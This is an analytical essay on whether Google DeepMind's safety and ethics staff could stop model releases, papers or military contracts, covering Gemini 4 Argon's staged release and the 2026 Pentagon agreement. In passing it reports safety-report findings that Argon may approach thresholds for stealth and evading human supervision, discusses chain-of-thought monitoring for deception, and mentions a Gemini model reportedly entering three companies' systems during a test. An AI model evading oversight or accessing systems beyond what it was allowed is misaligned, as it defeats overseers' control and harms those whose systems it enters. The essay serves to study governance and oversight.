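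The general release followed about two weeks later. By then Google had improved the protections against misuse and opened the Fairwind Program to more specialists, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Argon now had three layers of defence against jailbreaks, one of which monitors the model's reasoning and ends conversations that turn dangerous.

Argon's test results gave Google more reason for caution than Gemini 3 Pro's had. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the executive summary of Google's safety report, in which the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google also could not rule out that Argon was approaching a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which would help a model evade human supervision.

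The word "approaching" is awkward in a procedure built on thresholds. Whether a model that may be approaching a CCL needs a safety case depends on how Google interprets the word. thezvi found the report's table of thresholds sloppy and confusing, and disliked the model card's statement that the results of adversarial testing had "satisfied required launch thresholds". He also thought that the three leading laboratories' practical decisions had seemed reasonable so far, but that none of the laboratories would commit to anything.

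Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is otherwise far more detailed than its predecessor, at 217 pages compared with 25. It adds broad assessments of loss of control and of how far AI has automated Google DeepMind's own research. It found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though models were taking over some parts of the work. The extra pages give outsiders much more material for judging the model, and a record of the release decision would make them more useful still.

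Holding Argon back probably hurt Google commercially, because it was behind its competitors and had customers waiting. That counts in favour of its safety procedures. But the decision was public from the first day, and the executive who explained it was also responsible for getting the model to customers. Nobody at Google is known to have argued unsuccessfully for releasing Argon at once, or to have wanted it held back for longer. Anthropic had restricted one of its own models in a similar way, so Kavukcuoglu could have chosen a staged release without pressure from either of Google's teams. Staged releases may also have become routine. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, in late October and again gave it first to selected cybersecurity specialists.

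The laboratory publicly defended Argon's safety. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach on 13 October. Dragan's co-author, Raluca Ada Popa, is a computer security researcher. King, who had helped announce version 3.0 of the Framework a year earlier, did not sign the post. Her absence fits the fear that her team would lose influence after moving to global affairs, but companies choose bylines for many reasons, and she may have taken part in the decision without signing.

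### Control over publication

Researchers who cannot stop a release might still publish a paper warning people about it, which gives managers a reason to listen to them. Their influence therefore depends partly on who can block their papers.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Several current and former researchers described a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One employee said the laboratory had stopped research showing Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee also described a blocked paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses that managers feared would look like an attack on a competitor.

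Google DeepMind responded that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the laboratory told the Financial Times that researchers had been frustrated by spending time on papers that the company would later refuse to publish for strategic reasons, and that the changes would prevent this. The person also denied that the laboratory blocked papers about security flaws, saying it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

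A six-month wait has a commercial purpose. Google's researchers published the design behind modern chatbots in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. But an embargo meant to protect trade secrets can also delay a safety finding. If a researcher discovered that a training method made models more deceptive, competitors would keep using that method for another six months.

The blocked comparison with GPT-4 is more troubling because the reported objection was to the result. However, the account comes from one anonymous employee, and the research may have been flawed. The Gemini 3 Pro report is some evidence on the other side, since Google chose to publish the increase in manipulative techniques and the outside finding about deception. But Google also concluded in that report that the model was safe to release, and a researcher who disagreed would have had to get a separate paper through the review.

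Managers clearly have a veto over publishing papers. Nothing in the reports suggests that AGI safety or responsibility staff could use it to hold back another team's paper, such as one explaining how to train a dangerous ability into a model, though they may have been able to.

### How the cases divide

The table sorts the cases by outcome and by who objected. Gemini 3 Pro is not included because no objection to its release is known and nothing delayed it.

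| Outcome | Objection from the responsibility side | Objection from AGI safety staff | Objection from someone else, or no known objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Image generators and voice synthesis (RESIN) | None known | Gemini's pictures of people, after release (users); a paper comparing Gemini with GPT-4 (managers, by one account) |
| Delayed | None known | None known | Gemini 4 Argon (no known objector); Gemini 3.5 Pro (weak coding) |
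| Changed | Bard's use of personal pronouns (RESIN) | None known | Late publication of Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card (outside critics) |
| Overruled | Bard's release (two RESIN reviewers) | None known | None known |

Every known internal objection to a release on safety grounds came from the responsibility side, and some succeeded. The successful ones all came from RESIN, a team that no longer exists and was never part of Google DeepMind, so they are weak evidence of what King's staff could do, either inside the laboratory or after they left it.

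The lack of reported objections from AGI safety staff has several possible explanations. ASAT may resolve its concerns earlier, for example by putting a misuse probe into Gemini months before anyone discusses a launch. Its concerns are also mostly about systems more capable than those Google has released so far. It may have objected and been overruled without anyone telling a reporter. ASAT's leaders believe they have strong support from management, which makes them less likely to go to the press.

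How Google labeled a release seems to have mattered as much as which team objected to it. Google called Bard experimental in 2023 and Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental in 2025, though both were open to large numbers of people at the time. The label coincided with a lighter requirement for the reviewers' advice in Bard's case and for the model card in Gemini's. If a veto covers only finished products, the company can easily avoid it by calling a release experimental.

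### Why the public record misleads

A stop inside a company usually leaves no trace. Customers don't ask about a product they never saw. The reviewers got what they wanted, so they have no grievance to take to a journalist, and the product team would rather not advertise that it built something unsafe. Often there is no formal refusal. An engineer may mention a feature in conversation, see that a safety researcher is uneasy about it, and work on something else.

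Outsiders are more likely to hear about a release that went ahead over reviewers' objections than about one that reviewers stopped. The overruled reviewers may be angry enough to talk, and anyone can try the product and see what worried them. If, for example, safety staff objected to 15 releases and stopped ten, but only one of those stops became public along with three of the five defeats, outsiders would conclude that the staff usually lost, when they had won twice as often as they lost.

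The numbers are invented, and the bias can reverse when stopping a release helps the company's reputation. Google has good reason to publicize restricting Argon because the model was so capable, but less reason to mention a launch it postponed because a chatbot had encouraged a tester to harm himself.

The small number of known stops is therefore weak evidence that neither side had a veto. A well-documented case of reviewers being overruled is stronger evidence, because it shows that they could not block the release. RESIN's reviewers were overruled on Bard, so they had no veto over that release. No such case is known for ASAT or King's team, which could mean that they always prevailed, never pressed an objection, or were overruled without it becoming public.

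### What Google could disclose

Google could clear up most of this without revealing trade secrets. It has already published the number of reviews RESIN carried out in a year. It could publish the same figure for the Launch Review forum, along with how many releases the forum refused, sent back for more work, or approved over a written objection, and which team objected. Publishing the figures a year late would protect unreleased products. Several approvals over ASAT's objections would show that ASAT had no veto. A long run of approvals with no refusals would not prove that the forum was a formality, since teams might bring it only models they knew would pass.

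In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examines safety reports from three developers, including the one on Gemini 3 Pro, and argues that a reader should be able to follow a measured result to a claim about safety, and from there to the risk that remains. When a reader can't do this, they get the company's judgment with only a partial account of how it was reached. The Gemini 3 Pro report lets a reader follow the reasoning fairly well through the tests, but not through the approval. Google could fix this with a single page for each model, listing the body that approved the launch, the date, the teams represented, and any dissent.

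Approval and launch dates would be especially informative. If the forum approved a model a month after its planned launch, and the safety case changed in that month, somebody probably had the power to make the product team wait. The decision was probably made elsewhere if approval always came the day before a launch that the marketing staff had scheduled weeks earlier.

Accidents during testing should be recorded in the same way. In May 2026, a Gemini model reportedly entered three companies' systems during a test. A safety team's power would be clearer from a log of who had the authority to stop the testing, who asked them to, and how many hours passed before they acted than from a description of the team's duties, because nobody would have had time to prepare a response.

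## Whether either side could stop military work

Military contracts are a harder test of Google's internal checks than model releases. Opponents could cite Google's published rule against weapons work, and safety and ethics staff both had reasons to object. But management wanted to go ahead, so good arguments alone were unlikely to stop the contracts.

The US Defense Department keeps its classified networks separate from commercial ones, so Google can't see what a model running there is doing. Both sides' objections start from this fact. An ethics researcher might worry that Google would never learn whether its model had helped choose targets. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at the laboratory until June 2026, raises an AGI safety concern in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He expects any credible safety case from Google to rely heavily on monitoring a model's chain of thought for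 signs of deception. On a classified network, probably nobody with the right training would be reading it. He doesn't want Google's engineers to read military secrets, but hopes the armed forces will learn to do this monitoring themselves.

### The weapons ban and its removal

DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained an ethics board and a promise about military use when they sold the company in 2014. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Demis Hassabis as saying the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The sale contract isn't public, so it is unclear how long the condition was meant to last or who could enforce it. The 2023 merger made the condition even harder to apply, because Google could argue that Gemini was not simply DeepMind's technology.

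Google's own rule came from a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it in 2018 and several resigned, after which Google abandoned the project. That year Google published its first AI Principles, which ruled out surveillance that violated international norms and weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". These limits were narrower than the sale condition, since Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

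The ban had some effect. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later in 2018, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. That year DeepMind, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

Some staff thought the ban was too weak even while it was in force. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, around 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter asking the laboratory's leaders to cut off military users. They feared that these users were getting DeepMind's technology through Google's cloud contracts. They also wanted a new internal body to prevent military use in future, according to البوابة التقنية's *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024), which relays a report in TIME. Google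 replied that it was following its principles. The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) already reviewed projects against those principles, so the signatories evidently didn't think its reviews were enough.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. In a joint post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for leadership in AI and increasingly complex geopolitics. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google now promised human oversight, respect for international law and human rights, and projects whose likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks.

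An interviewer later asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 condition. He answered that the world had become much more dangerous and that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always weighed benefits against harms. He was partly right, since the 2018 principles included that test as well as the bans, but Google later dropped the bans. Turner objects that nobody can violate a principle of deciding case by case.

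The rewrite also made it harder for reviewers to object to a military project. They could previously point to a forbidden use, but now had to argue that the harms outweighed the benefits, perhaps against executives who had already decided otherwise. The old ban might not have blocked the agreement Google signed in 2026, because Gemini is a general-purpose model and injuring people is not its principal purpose. But Google would at least have had to explain how it could comply with the ban without knowing what the customer was doing.

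### The April 2026 agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI and xAI accepted terms similar to those the Pentagon wanted. By the time Google decided, it could see that refusing might be expensive and that competitors would probably supply the Pentagon anyway.

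Google signed on 27 April, about ten weeks before the deadline. The known terms come mainly from a report by The Information, which The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarizes. They allow the Pentagon to use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Work on such networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*.

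Under the contract, Google's models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that the words "should not" create no enforceable obligation. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each order to fire. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems under its own agreement.

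Google told its staff very little about its agreement with the Pentagon. Senior managers had repeatedly insisted that the company wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, according to a researcher cited in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Employees learned of the agreement from news stories shared in group chats. The closest Google came to announcing it was a note in an internal newsletter from Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. He wrote that Google strongly supported the "consensus" on lawful use of AI, but didn't mention that it was about to sign an agreement.

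Google's public-sector division called the agreement an extension of a contract from the previous November and said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If the agreement was only an amendment, Google may not have thought it needed a new ethics review. Turner had told colleagues in February about reports that Google had accepted "all lawful purposes" for the Pentagon's unclassified work, so managers may have settled the main question months earlier.

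AGI safety staff could do little with the Frontier Safety Framework to oppose the agreement. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL), so Google would not have needed a safety case to supply it to the Pentagon. The Framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, but the main objection was to who would use the model and how little Google would know about that use.

### Turner's attempt to change the decision

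Turner's essay is the most detailed public account of an attempt to stop the Pentagon agreement from inside Google. He began in January 2026 by opposing Google's sales of cloud services to immigration agencies, after federal officers killed at least two people. The Pentagon agreement soon became his main concern. He thought Google could tolerate losing 100 research engineers, but not Dean, its chief scientist and a co-lead of the Gemini project. The table lists the people he approached inside Google.

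| Approached | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Hassabis and Google Cloud's head, Thomas Kurian, in February | End sales to immigration agencies | No reply |
| Colleagues, in late February | Sign a petition asking Dean to oppose an unethical military deal | About 250 signatures |
| Dean, in early March | Sign a court brief supporting Anthropic | Dean signed |
| Google's legal department, in March | File a brief on the company's behalf | Google did not file one |
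| Dean, on 17 March | Lead a new body to review military contracts | Dean did not take up the idea |
| Hassabis, on 1 April | Consider a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight | Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff |
| The two policy staff, in April | Evaluate the proposal | No evaluation reached Turner |

Under the proposal, people would have to keep appropriate control over each use of force, and Google's AI could not be used to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. It would still allow missile defence and logistics. Seven senior employees, two of them from Google Cloud, would review defence contracts and report to the chief scientist.

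Even this body would not have had a veto. It could have delayed a contract by at most ten days, after which Google could have overruled it. But Google would have had to tell all its AI staff each year when it had overruled the body. It also could not have dissolved the body without giving notice and disclosing the body's unresolved findings. Turner wanted to make it harder for the company to weaken the new rules quietly, as he thought it had done with the 2018 principles.

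Turner's attempt ended with the policy staff, one of whom sent him to more junior colleagues. They seemed enthusiastic but told him an answer would take months. He reminded the senior staff of the Pentagon's deadline and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but they did not reply. Google signed 26 days after he wrote to Hassabis, and Turner left on 9 June.

Turner describes dealing with executives, lawyers and policy staff, but he doesn't describe any review by the RSC or the AGI Safety Council. Legg, who leads the AGI Safety Council, had signed the 2018 pledge, and Turner criticizes him and other signatories for staying at Google. Turner doesn't say whether he asked Legg for help.

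This account of a failed campaign comes from one person, Turner, and some of his inferences are weak. He guesses from the lack of binding limits in the contract that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean might have made the threat without securing those limits. Turner accepts that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for not answering. The researcher who told Transformer about management's assurances could have been Turner himself. However, IBTimes UK reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at the laboratory, separately told Bloomberg that the company had encouraged worried staff to trust its leaders.

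Turner probably had some influence on the customer. Turner had recruited Dean and several other signatories of the brief for Anthropic, and The New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures on it had made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google. The officials feared that Google would withdraw again, as it had from Project Maven, but the deal was signed anyway.

### Demands for independent oversight

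On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees, many of them from Google DeepMind, sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google had no other way to guarantee that its technology would not contribute to serious harm. Turner signed the letter, although he would have set a different limit on what Google should refuse. The letter had less than a sixth as many signatures as the Maven petition, and Google faced more government pressure than it had in 2018.

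Some British staff tried to gain bargaining power through a union. In May 2026, Google DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The vote measured support among union members, not among all the laboratory's British employees. The members wanted Google to restore its commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, create an independent ethics oversight body, and let workers refuse projects on moral grounds. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported that Google turned down the initial request but offered discussions.

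A right to refuse would let engineers decline work they object to without necessarily affecting the contract, because Google could give the work to someone else. An independent body might do more, but only if it saw contracts before Google signed them and Google had to follow its decisions. Turner's proposed body would have seen contracts, but its members would have been senior Google employees whose advice the company could reject.

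Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained in June that independent oversight was missing, and he resigned in October. He told the BBC that Google's governance was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified uses of AI, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. He also thought current models were not robust enough for such work.

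Liguori resigned later that month. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, and that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the Pentagon agreement became public. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that she told the BBC employees were afraid to speak because it might damage their careers. Google replied that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Such channels and policies would not necessarily give an employee influence over a contract.

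### Whether joined teams would have done better

Staff may have lost because the division left them without a common channel. The head of a single department for safety and responsibility could have taken an objection to Hassabis, with evidence about both deception and civilian harm. Instead, Turner spent about a week trying to go through his managers, then messaged Hassabis directly. There is no public record of a joint objection from the leaders of ASAT and Helen King's team, which the policy staff might have found harder to ignore.

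The known facts better fit the other reading, that no internal body had authority over the contract, however Google arranged its teams. In April 2026 King's team was still part of the laboratory, and both it and ASAT ultimately answered to Hassabis. An objection from a joint department would therefore have reached Hassabis, as Turner's proposal did. He had already helped remove the weapons ban and publicly defended working with governments.

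Opponents also organized across teams, sharing an internal discussion channel and signing the same letters. TechRadar's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* reported that René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software, resigned over the agreement even though he wasn't on either side of the laboratory's division. DeepMind's technical safety and ethics teams were already separate in 2018, when employees defeated Project Maven, so the separation can't explain why staff won then and lost in 2026. The threat of government retaliation and competitors' willingness to sign might explain the difference.

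Google did stop military work in one important case. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among the successful entries. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reported a spokesperson's statement that the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective.

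Reviewers may have stopped the project, or they may have objected to something managers already wanted to drop. Withdrawing was also easier than refusing the April agreement, because the contest was obviously connected to weapons and Google could leave it without rejecting the Pentagon's terms for all its AI contractors. Google left two weeks before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, when the consequences of refusal were less clear. The review shows that an ethics objection could matter for a specific project, but not that the same reviewers had any power over a general supply contract.

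The most important unknown is whether the RSC reviewed the April agreement and, if so, what it advised. Its published remit covers the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations, which might not include a sale by Google's public-sector division. In October Google told the BBC that it followed a consistent process for public-sector contracts, including checks against its AI Principles, but did not identify the reviewers.

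If the RSC never saw the agreement, merging the teams would have made little difference without a new rule requiring such contracts to go to the council. If the RSC advised against signing, management overruled it, and the council needed more power. If the RSC approved the agreement, it matters whether its members had heard the objections from both teams. A merged team might have changed the council's advice only in this last case, and Google could still have signed.
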